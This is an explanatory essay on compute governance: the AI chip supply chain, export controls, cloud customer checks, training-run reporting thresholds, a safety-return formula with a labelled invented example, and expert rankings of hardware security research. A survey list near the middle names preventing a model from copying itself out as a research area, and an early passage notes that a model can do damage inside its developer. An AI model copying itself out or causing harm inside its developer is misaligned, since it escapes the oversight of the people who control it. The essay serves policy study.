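# Compute safety: which controls on AI chips, cloud services and training runs reduce the most risk for their cost

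## Why computing power is a place to regulate AI

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI systems. The most capable systems need vast amounts of it, nearly all from specialised chips that a few companies make. Governments and researchers have therefore tried to reduce the risks of AI by controlling compute, an approach called compute governance. Measures include licensing chip exports, requiring cloud companies to check who their customers are, requiring developers to report large training runs, and building limits into chips. Some of these are law and others are only designs, and they differ widely in cost and in which risks they address.

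In 2021, regulating AI through computing power was still mostly an idea among researchers. It became policy in October 2022, when the United States barred the sale of the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations. A US executive order in 2023 and the European Union's AI Act in 2024 then imposed duties on developers of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. A later order revoked the US one in January 2025. Some of the research has since turned to engineering. For example, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorted 20 proposed hardware mechanisms by whether anyone could build them yet.

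### Training a model and running it

A modern AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, and a recipe for combining them with an input. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's outputs on a huge body of data come close to the desired ones. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which is counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The computation used in a training run is measured in total FLOP, and a chip's speed in FLOP per second.

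Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and training, estimates that the largest publicly known training run, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024, performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. If a cluster of 100,000 H100s achieved 40% of that speed in practice, a run of Grok 4's size would take 12.5 million seconds, or nearly five months. With 1,000 chips, it would take about 40 years.

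Developers spend this much because more compute has reliably produced better models. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) bases part of its general case for compute governance on scaling laws, which describe how a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute grows, though particular skills can appear less predictably. By the paper's figures, the compute used to train notable models grew by a factor of 350 million in 13 years.

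Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, takes far less compute per copy than training it, perhaps a few dozen chips, but a popular product runs many copies at once. OpenAI used about half of its 2025 compute for research and training and about half to serve roughly a billion users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). In 2024, most of the research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. A rule about large training runs therefore covers only a minority of a developer's computing.

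Sastry and colleagues expect regulators to target harmful uses of AI, as they do with products in most industries, but doubt that this would be enough for the gravest risks. Anyone with a model's weights can run a copy on hardware too modest to notice. Even a small use can do great harm, because one person who gets a pathogen design from a model can share it with everyone. A model can also do damage inside the company that trained it, before any release. Training a frontier model is easier to oversee because it happens in a few large facilities and takes long enough for someone to inspect it.

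This argument assumes that the worst dangers come from the models with the largest training runs, which may be false for narrow systems. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, needed fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A rule strict enough to catch a dangerous model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. The assumption also weakens over time, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

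### From chip design to training run

An AI chip is a processor built for AI work in data centres. Analysts compare chip designs using the H100-equivalent, which expresses an amount of compute as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* bases the conversion on peak speed with 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, though real performance can differ from the specifications. Nvidia designed about 65.5% of the AI compute, measured in H100-equivalents, that the main suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google far behind in second place, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google's partner Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026, double the previous quarter, according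 to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

A factory then prints the design onto silicon wafers. Epoch AI estimates that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, has about 90% of the world's advanced fabrication. The most advanced processes depend on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes.

The bare chip still needs high-bandwidth memory, which comes in stacks that can feed it data quickly enough. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make these stacks, and TSMC joins them to the bare chip in a step called advanced packaging. Fabrication happens roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens roughly eight weeks before.

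Buyers install the chips in data centres, usually within weeks or a few months. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Owners often rent their chips to others. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, own very little hardware and rent from cloud companies, so most of the chips they use belong to third parties that keep their own records. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the top five developers together probably use less than half of the world's AI compute.

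Each kind of control takes hold at particular points on this path.

| Stage | Controls that act there |
|---|---|
| Design | On-chip usage controls, which measure or limit what a chip may do; features that let a chip give evidence of its location |
| Fabrication, memory and packaging | Export licences for chipmaking machines and memory; the first entry in a chip registry |
| Sale and shipment | Export licences for chips, inspections, action against smuggling |
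| Installation in a data centre | Location verification, searches for hidden sites, physical security |
| Cloud rental | Know-your-customer (KYC) checks on who the customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for |
| Training run | Reporting above a compute threshold; technical checks on what the chips are computing |
| Storing and running the finished model | Protection of the weights against theft; KYC checks on large-scale use |

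### What makes compute governable

AI needs computing power, data, algorithms and skilled people. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power is the easiest of these to govern because it can be detected, withheld and measured, and because few firms make the chips that provide it.

AI facilities have become easier to detect as they have grown. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues described AI supercomputers that drew up to dozens of megawatts. By November 2026 the largest site, which serves Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle in Indiana, could draw about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI explains that outsiders find these sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images, then use building permits to help estimate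 their capacity. Its *AI data centers* covers 86 sites, including a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. More than half of the compute remains unmapped, though not necessarily because anyone has hidden it, and photographs of a building don't show what its chips are computing.

Chips are excludable because they are physical objects. A chip that works for one user is unavailable to another, and whoever holds it can refuse a customer or shut it off. Access to a published algorithm can't be restricted this way, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. But a seller can exclude a buyer only while it knows where the chips go. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that trade data are consistent with smugglers having moved more than $3 billion of chips into China through Malaysia.

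An inspector can count chips and look up their speed, but it is harder to establish how much computing a training run used. Ansari found that none of the EU, the US and the UK had an independent technical way to check the figures that developers report. Most proposals for stricter control are attempts to close this gap.

Concentration makes control practical because a government can reach most of the supply through a handful of firms. Some steps in the chain have one to three companies, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge. By comparison, the products that nuclear exporters jointly control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each. TSMC's share of all contract chipmaking, including older processes, rose from 71% in the second quarter of 2025 to 75% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*.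 Samsung had 6% and China's SMIC 5%.

Memory and packaging look like especially convenient places to regulate AI chips. In 2025 the four largest US designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, but only about 12% of advanced processor wafers. Most of the world's advanced wafers go into phones, computers and networking equipment, so counting chips at the packaging stage would barely affect the rest of the electronics industry. There is some evidence that controls on memory work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) estimates that Samsung shipped 7 million memory stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024 alone, and the US export controls that followed effectively closed that market. The size of that last month's shipments also suggests that buyers stockpile when they expect a control.

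The supply chain's concentration makes hardware controls possible, but it is not permanent. China is building its own supply chain, and Ansari argues that the period in which such controls are possible is getting shorter, while the most ambitious ones need years of development.

### Seeing, steering and enforcing

Sastry and colleagues sort compute policy into three government uses (visibility, allocation and enforcement) and give four example mechanisms for each.

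Visibility means knowing who is developing and using advanced AI, and on what scale. Public information about data centres gives a rough picture, and reports from developers and cloud companies add detail. An international registry could track each chip from owner to owner. Authorities could also use software to learn what kind of work a cluster is doing without seeing the customer's data. Cloud companies already keep some of the necessary records, such as chip-hours and network traffic, for billing and maintenance. Traffic records can help distinguish training from serving users, because a cluster that serves users has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored on site.

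Allocation means changing who gets compute and what they use it for. Public computing centres for universities do this by adding supply, and export controls do it by denying access. The boldest version in the paper is a compute reserve, in which one or more governments would buy most of the advanced chips at market price and release them at a pace they judged safe. In one example, the reserve fills half of each order and holds back the rest for at least six months. The paper notes that a reserve would tie up a great deal of money in chips that lose value every year, and would give officials a degree of power over a whole technology that societies rarely grant.

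Technical controls on chips could help enforce rules on AI. For example, a chip could have fast connections to only a small number of others, which would leave it useful for modest jobs but poor for frontier training. Several parties could also share a cryptographic start switch, so that no single party could begin a very large run, much as nuclear weapons need codes before anyone can arm them. Chips with such limited connections did not exist in 2024, and the shared switch is a more speculative idea.

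The paper is better read as a survey of options than as a recommendation, because its 19 authors disagreed about which mechanisms were desirable. Several worked at OpenAI, which Heim and colleagues cite as a reason for suspicion. They also warn that close monitoring can leak private and commercial information, and that control over compute can entrench the power of whoever holds it.

### Four routes to harm

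How much a control reduces risk depends on how the harm would happen. Four routes to harm matter most here, and a control that blocks one may not affect the others.

A developer that obeys the law may still take too much risk. It buys its chips legally and files its reports, but trains or uses a dangerous model anyway, perhaps because a competitor is close behind. Such a company is the easiest kind to monitor, since it has no wish to hide its data centres and will mostly answer questions truthfully. But monitoring prevents harm only if someone has the authority to act on the information and is willing to use it.

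A barred actor, such as a company under export controls, a hostile military or a criminal group, may still obtain compute. It can smuggle chips, buy them through a front company, or use remote access, which means running work on chips in someone else's data centre. These actors lie, so a control that depends on people filling in forms honestly does little unless somebody checks the forms against evidence.

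Two rival governments might both prefer to limit dangerous training, yet each may refuse because it cannot check whether the other is cheating. Satellites can find large buildings, but an agreement about training needs evidence of what happens inside them, without revealing military or commercial secrets. A state that wanted to cheat would have a government's resources and physical possession of the chips. Ansari finds that the mechanisms such a treaty would most need are also the least mature, and would take another 18 months to four years to develop, then about four more years to be built into enough chips.

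Finally, someone may steal the model weights. The thief then avoids months of training in a visible data centre and needs only enough chips to run the model. Preventing theft depends on security where the weights are stored. Reporting rules and limits on training do not address it, and restrictions on compute can at most limit how many copies the thief runs afterwards.

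## How to estimate safety gained per unit of cost

Hiring export inspectors, collecting reports from developers and redesigning chips might all prevent some harm, but they cost very different amounts and target different people. One way to compare them is by safety return, the expected reduction in severe harm divided by the full cost. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for severe harm at more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage. That threshold is sensible for controls that are worth their cost only if they prevent large harms.

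Most of the inputs to such an estimate are guesses, but it is still worth making because two people who disagree about a control can use it to find which guess they disagree about.

### The formula

For a single year, the benefit of a control is the product of five numbers:

- R, the severe harm to expect that year without the control
- S, the share of that harm that depends on the kind of compute the control acts on
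- C, the coverage: the share of that compute the control reaches
- D, the chance that the control prevents a violation or that someone notices it in time
- A, the chance that someone then stops the harm

The total benefit is the sum of these products over the years the control keeps working, minus N, any new risk the control creates. A mechanism that still needs research may never work or may come too late, so its benefit is also multiplied by p, the chance that the research yields something usable in time. For a measure that already exists, p is 1.

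**Safety return = p × (sum over years of R × S × C × D × A − N) ÷ cost**

R often doesn't affect how controls rank, even though it is the number people argue about most. If two controls both act on smuggled chips, R is the same for both and cancels out when they are compared. Someone who puts R at one in ten and someone who puts it at one in a thousand can then agree on which control is better value, though not on whether either is worth its cost. R does matter when the controls act on different routes to harm, such as smuggling and the theft of model weights.

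Each control needs a separate estimate of coverage for each route (a law-abiding developer that takes too much risk, a barred actor, a rival state, a thief), because an average over all chips can badly overstate coverage for some of them. If a control reaches 95% of AI chips and the other 5% belong to smugglers, it has excellent coverage against a careless company but none against a smuggler.

D also depends on who the attacker is. Ansari describes three levels of attacker for controls built into chips. Companies that want to avoid fees or paperwork will mostly look for weaknesses in software. Well-funded non-state groups can also attack selected chips physically, for instance by measuring their power use to extract a secret key. A state can take chips apart in a specialised laboratory, although this is impractical for thousands of chips. It can also plant a flaw at the factory, which can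 affect chips on that scale. Ansari concludes that imperfect protection can still be useful, provided that cheating costs companies and non-state groups more than complying, and that cheating by a state leaves evidence. Against a state, then, D is mostly the chance of finding that evidence before the forbidden training run finishes.

Advocates of a control tend to leave out N. People disagree about its size for the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that building location checks into American chips would give attackers new ways into the systems that run on them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group, replies that companies could add the checks through a software update that could not read customers' data or monitor their work.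 If the critics are right, N could be large because the same flaw would be in a great many chips.

The cost has four parts: public spending, companies' compliance costs, any loss of computing performance in the chips, and harm to diplomatic relations and civil liberties. The last has no market price. Ansari expects chip-importing countries to resist any mechanism that lets producing countries switch chips off remotely, and argues that perfect privacy and perfect verification are incompatible. Any dollar figure for these harms would be arbitrary, so it is more informative to calculate the return without them and then ask how large they would have to be to change the ranking.

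### A worked example

The table compares a reporting rule for large training runs with on-chip metering, in which the chip counts its own operations and slows down once it uses up its licensed allowance. **All the numbers are invented.** R is 1 for both controls, and the figures cover one year and exclude new risks.

| | Reporting | On-chip metering |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the risk that depends on this compute (S) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
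| Coverage (C) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance of preventing or noticing a violation in time (D) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance that someone then stops the harm (A) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.072 | 0.13 |
| Chance of arriving in time (p) | 1 | 0.3 |
| Expected benefit | 0.072 | 0.039 |
| Cost | $10 million | $200 million |
| Expected benefit per $10 million | 0.072 | 0.0019 |

Reporting has higher coverage because a law can apply to every large developer at once, while meters would exist only in new chips. Metering is better at catching violations because it doesn't depend on developers reporting honestly. If metering worked, it would remove 13% of the risk, compared with 7.2% for reporting. But it probably won't be ready in time and it costs 20 times as much, so reporting removes about 37 times as much expected risk per dollar.

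Now suppose the law requires reports but gives no official the power to halt a run. A falls to zero, and so does the whole product. However good the reports are, metering then provides more safety per unit of cost, whatever its price.

The result is less fragile than this suggests, because reporting remains the better option per dollar as long as A is above roughly 0.005 and the other numbers are unchanged. A 1% chance that an alarming report leads a minister, a court or the company's own board to intervene would be enough. A reporting rule without formal powers might therefore still be good value, but only if somebody can name the people who would act and say what they would do.

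The same method works for costs that have no market price, such as leaks of commercial secrets. Reporting's return would fall to that of metering if its total cost, including damage from leaks, reached about $370 million. The leaks would therefore have to do more than about $360 million of damage to make reporting worse value than metering.

Accounting for how long each control stays useful narrows the gap but doesn't close it. If $10 million paid for three useful years of reporting and $200 million paid for ten useful years of metering, reporting would still be about 11 times better per dollar.

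Errors build up quickly when factors are multiplied like this. If each of four factors could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors are unrelated, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about four, and a comparison between two such products by a factor of about seven. A 37-fold difference is probably too large to be explained by these errors, but a threefold difference is such weak evidence that it is better to call the two controls tied.

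The smallest factor usually deserves the most attention. Raising reporting's coverage from 0.9 to 1.0 would lift its benefit only from 0.072 to 0.08, while raising the chance that someone acts from 0.2 to 0.4 would double the benefit to 0.144 and might require only a short piece of legislation.

### The next dollar, and controls that need each other

These figures are average returns, meaning total benefit divided by total cost. A government deciding whether to expand an existing control needs the marginal return, the extra benefit from the next dollar. If an agency's first $20 million of inspections covers 60% of chip shipments and its second $20 million covers another 10%, the average return on the full $40 million is 1.75 percentage points of coverage per million dollars, but the second $20 million adds only 0.5 points per million. The programme may therefore be well worth keeping even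 if expanding it further would be a poor use of money.

When a mechanism has a large fixed cost, the first safeguard costs more than those added later. Designing a secure chip is expensive, but once customers have installed it, another check that runs on the same hardware may cost little.

The marginal return can also be negative. Ansari describes a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up the rival's own chip development, while lax ones let evasion continue. If the model is right, tightening a control past some point costs money and reduces safety.

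A high ratio of safety to cost doesn't show how much more safety extra spending on the same control would buy. Twenty reporting rules would cost as much as one metering programme but add no more safety than a single rule, because each would collect the same reports. A government with $210 million could pay for both controls in the table, so the useful comparison is between metering and other uses of the remaining $200 million.

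Ranking controls one at a time doesn't work when they depend on each other. In the simple version of the example, reporting achieves nothing unless officials have the legal power to halt a training run, and officials don't know when to use that power without reports. Together the two controls are worth 0.072, but each is worth nothing alone. If each is instead valued by the benefit that would be lost without it, both are worth the full 0.072, and adding them gives twice the real benefit.

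Controls can also overlap. Suppose that customer checks by cloud companies and location checks on chips would each catch half of all violations. If their failures are unrelated, the two together catch 75%, so whichever is added second contributes only 25 percentage points. If both miss the same skilled smugglers, the second adds nothing.

Analysts can avoid this problem by estimating the safety gained from packages of controls that could work together, then removing one control at a time to see how much of that safety is lost. Ansari cites a RAND analysis consistent with this approach, which recommends pairing methods that detect large computations with checks on who the customer is.

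### What experts said about hardware research

Researchers have tried to rank some of these measures with real data, but none of them measured a reduction in harm. O'Brien and colleagues collected opinions about research areas, another group combined opinions with a count of existing projects, and Ansari rated how close mechanisms are to being usable.

Between December 2024 and March 2025, O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 took part. Respondents rated only areas they knew. On a five-point scale, they rated how much they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (importance) and that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress (tractability). An area's score is importance times tractability, with a maximum of 25. The final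 ranking covers the 76 areas that received at least three ratings on each question.

The tractability question is useful because respondents estimate what a fixed amount of additional money would achieve, which is its marginal return. These are the results for the seven hardware and infrastructure areas and for two areas of model security relevant to weight theft. The number of people who rated each area is in brackets.

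| Area | Rank of 76 | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing and isolation | 23 | 4.57 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 15.67 |
| Weight security and key management | 31 | 4.50 (4) | 3.25 (4) | 14.63 |
| Continuous monitoring and incident response | 33 | 3.86 (7) | 3.71 (7) | 14.33 |
| Data centre security | 34 | 4.14 (7) | 3.43 (7) | 14.20 |
| Supply chain integrity | 41 | 4.57 (7) | 3.00 (6) | 13.71 |
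| Access control and interface hardening | 44 | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 |
| Tamper-evidence and tamper-proofing | 48 | 3.57 (7) | 3.57 (7) | 12.76 |
| Monitoring and verification built into hardware | 49 | 3.57 (7) | 3.50 (6) | 12.50 |
| Chips that compute on encrypted data | 61 | 3.57 (7) | 3.00 (7) | 10.71 |

None of these came near the top. Forecasting which abilities appear as models grow scored 21.25, and tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons scored 20.22. Monitoring and verification built into hardware, the hardware area closest to compute governance, came 49th.

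That placing is very uncertain. Data centre security, tamper-proofing, built-in monitoring and chips for encrypted data were all among the ten areas on which respondents disagreed most. With seven raters and that much disagreement, the average importance rating for built-in monitoring could easily be half a point higher or lower, which would move it to 34th or 60th place. Mostly different people rated hardware and the leading areas, and one group may have been harsher. One can conclude little more than that the hardware specialists weren't excited about what $10 million would do for on-chip verification.

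O'Brien and colleagues describe eight areas as highly important but not tractable at this scale, all of them either security engineering or work on understanding the inside of models. Their table of the largest gaps between importance and tractability lists nine:

- access control and interface hardening
- supply chain integrity
- the mechanisms and limits of models' reasoning
- preventing a model from copying itself out
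- weight security and key management
- confidential computing
- detecting modified models or poisoned data
- eliciting what a model knows but doesn't say
- iterated distillation and amplification, a method of training stronger models with the help of weaker ones

The last fits neither description. "Not tractable" is a strong phrase for these scores, because only access control and preventing self-copying averaged below 3, the neutral point. Respondents seem to have doubted that $10 million was enough, so the researchers recommend larger programmes over two to five years for infrastructure security.

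The survey deliberately excluded policy, so its ranking omits export licences, customer checks and reporting duties, which are the compute controls that governments use now. The ranking can help compare hardware projects with each other, but not with hiring inspectors.

### A ranking that divides by effort

Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, came closer to a true ratio of benefit to cost. A workshop of 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated possible projects for importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take, including the difficulty of coordinating people as well as money. The researchers then searched public sources for existing work on each project, and calculated:

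**Cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (number of existing efforts + 1))**

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If nine groups already work on a problem, the formula assigns a new group one tenth of the value. This is a crude allowance for diminishing returns, and it makes sense when the groups do the same thing. It works badly when they complement each other, for example when one team designs a secure chip and another tries to break it.

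Before averaging, the researchers converted the importance ratings from 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the wording of the instructions. If all 14 participants rated a project, one participant changing a 4 to a 5 would raise its average by about 6.4 points, which is more than the 5.9-point gap between the first and fifth projects on the importance list.

Two hardware projects ranked high for importance but scored very low for cost-effectiveness. Confidential computing, which isolates code and data inside a processor while they are in use, ranked fourth for importance out of 68 projects, with a score of 42.73. Its cost-effectiveness score was 0.02, the lowest of the 20 projects whose scores the researchers list in full. A tamper-proof hardware module for storing and using model weights ranked ninth for importance, with 35.54, and scored 0.03 for cost-effectiveness. The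 most cost-effective project was a public collection of security guides and training materials, which scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness but only 8.75 for importance.

Judging by the published scores, the formula divided the importance of confidential computing by roughly 2,000 and that of the guides by about 4. The scores therefore depend almost entirely on the estimates of effort and the count of existing work, and both are unreliable. The effort estimates come from seven people, and the count leaves out work that companies and governments keep secret. Such work is probably common in chip security, so the true figure for hardware could be even lower than 0.02.

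A ratio can also mislead someone with a large budget. The collection of guides ranked first because it is very cheap. Once it exists, spending another million dollars on guides will achieve little, and the expensive hardware may still be needed.

Protocols for auditing AI companies scored well on both importance (36.83) and cost-effectiveness (1.74). This is the most relevant result for compute policy, since it suggests that checking companies may be a far cheaper way to gain security than rebuilding their hardware. But the researchers' declared interests also matter most here. Three of them work for Irregular, which sells security assessments, audits and red-teaming (hired attacks that test a system's defences), and two of the three are co-founders with equity. Irregular's staff also helped to design the study, in which auditing protocols and red-teaming specifications were the two most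 cost-effective projects after the guides. Another contributor co-founded a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents, and a risk framework for agents also scored well.

The disclosure is unusually frank, and RAND gave it to independent reviewers before they assessed the paper. The scores came from workshop participants and people interviewed about effort, but the researchers recruited both groups through professional networks. This doesn't show that the result is wrong, but the case for audits needs support from people who don't sell audits.

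The two rankings do agree about confidential computing. Both groups of experts considered it very important but doubted that modest effort would make much progress. If they are right, a small grant for this work would probably achieve little, and funders should either commit a lot of money or spend it elsewhere.

### Whether a mechanism will exist in time

Neither ranking gives p, the chance that research produces a usable mechanism in time. Ansari's readiness ratings are a starting point. They adapt technology readiness levels, a nine-step scale that engineers use to describe how close an invention is to working equipment:

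| Rating | Readiness levels | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | 7–9 | Working prototypes or production systems exist |
| Near-term | 4–6 | Needs engineering but no fundamental research |
| Requires R&D | 2–3 | Technically plausible, but no working prototype |
| Speculative | 1 | An idea without a clear way to build it |

Ansari assigned the ratings from a review of the literature and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Several mechanisms appear more than once in the summary because a simple version is ready and a stronger one isn't. Eight of the 20 mechanisms have some version in the top category. Most of these monitor activity, like power monitoring, or work through administrative decisions, like export licences. Of the six mechanisms for verifying someone's claims about their computing, only physical inspection is deployable now.

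Ansari singles out four technologies for early research funding: on-chip metering, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, a tamper-proof processor that keeps verifiable records of what a chip has done, and licences that the hardware enforces. All four are in the "requires R&D" category. Ansari chose them based on a judgement about what treaties would need, and did not estimate what each would cost or how much harm it would prevent.

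Turning a readiness rating into p requires a view about when the danger comes. On Ansari's development and roll-out times, work on metering that began in 2026 would start to reduce risk between about 2031 and 2034. Someone who expects most of the risk before 2030 should set p close to zero for metering and spend on inspectors, reports and audits. Someone who expects serious danger to last through the 2030s could reasonably choose 0.3 or more, and would also count more years of benefit. I expect this disagreement to affect the estimate more than most disagreements about engineering, because it changes both p and the number of years of benefit.

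### What is known about costs

Published figures are firmest for public spending. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the US government $12 million between 2026 and 2031. The money would pay for ten staff at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, at an average of $240,000 a year each. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act* (2024) put the cost of an earlier bill on remote access to chips at $8 million over 2024–2029. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283* (2026) estimates that a bill against foreign entities that gain illicit access to American AI models would cost $35 million over 2026–2031, mainly for online platforms for sharing information about threats. The invented $10 million for reporting is therefore a realistic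 cost to the government for a small regulatory programme.

The $12 million from the government's budget may be the smallest part of the Chip Security Act's cost. The Congressional Budget Office expects the bill's new mandate on companies to cost less than $214 million a year, the legal threshold for a large mandate. But that mandate only requires firms that don't need an export licence to hand over information on request. Exporters of advanced chips already need a licence, and US law doesn't count new licence conditions as a mandate. Neither estimate therefore includes what companies would spend on audits or location trackers, so dividing the bill's benefit by $12 million would greatly overstate the return.

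Compliance costs also depend on how many firms a rule covers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The agency estimated that the rule would directly affect about 25 main providers, plus almost 2,000 resellers at the upper bound, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*. If each firm spent $100,000 (an invented figure), the total would be $2.5 million for the main providers alone and about $200 million with the resellers included. The broader version would have to prevent about 80 times as much harm to be equally good value.

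A proposed amendment that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would direct the Commerce Department to analyse what chip security mechanisms would cost and recommend a feasible, cost-effective set that detects smuggling effectively and preserves American leadership in technology. Such a study could supply two of the missing terms for these mechanisms, the cost to industry and the chance of catching a diverted chip.

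## Reporting large training runs

Training-run reporting requires developers to tell an authority about training runs, or the resulting models, above a compute threshold. The developer first estimates how much compute a planned run will use. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer notifies the authority, preferably before training begins. It then supplies documents, such as the results of tests for dangerous abilities and an account of how it protects the model's weights. In response, the authority may ask for more information, order changes or keep the model off the market.

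European Union law includes all of these steps. Three American states regulate developers above a threshold but don't require notice of individual runs. A federal order that did require such notice lasted only about 15 months.

### Estimating the compute

For a language model, the usual estimate is:

**Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

The parameters are the model's weights, and the tokens are the words and word fragments in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each token. Multiplying by the weight and adding the result takes two, and working out how to adjust the weight afterwards takes about four.

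Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ and a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold in American laws. A developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can tell by then which rules will apply.

The other common method is to multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip, would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at peak speed. If a developer assumes that its chips ran at 40% of peak speed when they ran at 35%, its estimate will be 14% too high.

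Heim and Koessler think the exact method of counting compute isn't critical, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold each year, but the method does matter for runs close to the legal threshold. A developer whose model used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could escape the American laws by leaving out a tenth of the total, perhaps without lying. The developer of a run as large as Grok 4's, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have to hide four fifths of it.

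### What belongs in the total

The formula describes pre-training, one long training run on a fixed body of text. Developers now do a great deal of computing after that run, and some before it.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. In 2024 it typically used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and 14% in the largest case Heim and Koessler knew of, apart from one small robotics model. They recommend leaving fine-tuning out of the compute count, because many companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model and would have to recount each version. But they also cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can add as much ability as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. They suggest that regulators lower the threshold by a factor of about ten to allow for this.

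Compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to count. The model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. Much of the compute goes into generating attempts, including ones the developer throws away, so the developer needs hardware records to calculate the total, not just the number of training tokens. Reinforcement learning has grown a lot since 2024, so the 1% figure is a poor guide to recent models.

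Synthetic data is text that one model writes for training another. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B would use about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to write 5 trillion tokens, a tenth of the compute used to train it. If a company then trains three models on that text, it isn't obvious whether to count the full amount toward each model's total or a third of it.

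The laws answer these questions differently. A recital (an explanatory passage) in the EU's AI Act counts pre-training, synthetic data and fine-tuning before release. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) counts the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer, but doesn't mention synthetic data. It also defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, the threshold amount of compute, so a start-up that lightly fine-tunes another company's giant model doesn't become one.

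Other gaps are easier to exploit. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that nobody has specified how to count the compute for a product that combines several separately trained models. The 2023 US order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained "primarily" on biological sequences. A developer could avoid this threshold by keeping biological data below half the total, even if the model was just as good at biology.

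*Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing regimes and finds that none attaches a duty to inference, the compute a model uses after release. A model can often solve harder problems if it has longer to work on them, and *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that this could make a model below the threshold as powerful as one above it. However, a model as weak as GPT-4 might not be able to make good use of 100,000 times more inference. Adding inference to the training total would cause a different problem, because whether a model was over the threshold would then depend on how each customer used it.

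### What the laws require

| Rule | Trigger | What the developer supplies | Deadline | Maximum penalty | Does anyone check the compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for mainly biological data | Current and planned training, security of the weights, results of red-teaming | Applied to plans as well as current runs | None stated in the order | No |
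| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notification, model evaluations, risk assessments, reports of serious incidents | Two weeks for notification | 3% of global turnover | Not routinely, but the Commission can request information |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Safety framework, report on each new model, summaries of risk from internal use, incident reports | 15 days for incidents | $1 million | No, and developers need not state one |
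| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, plus registration | 72 hours for incidents | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No, and developers need not state one |
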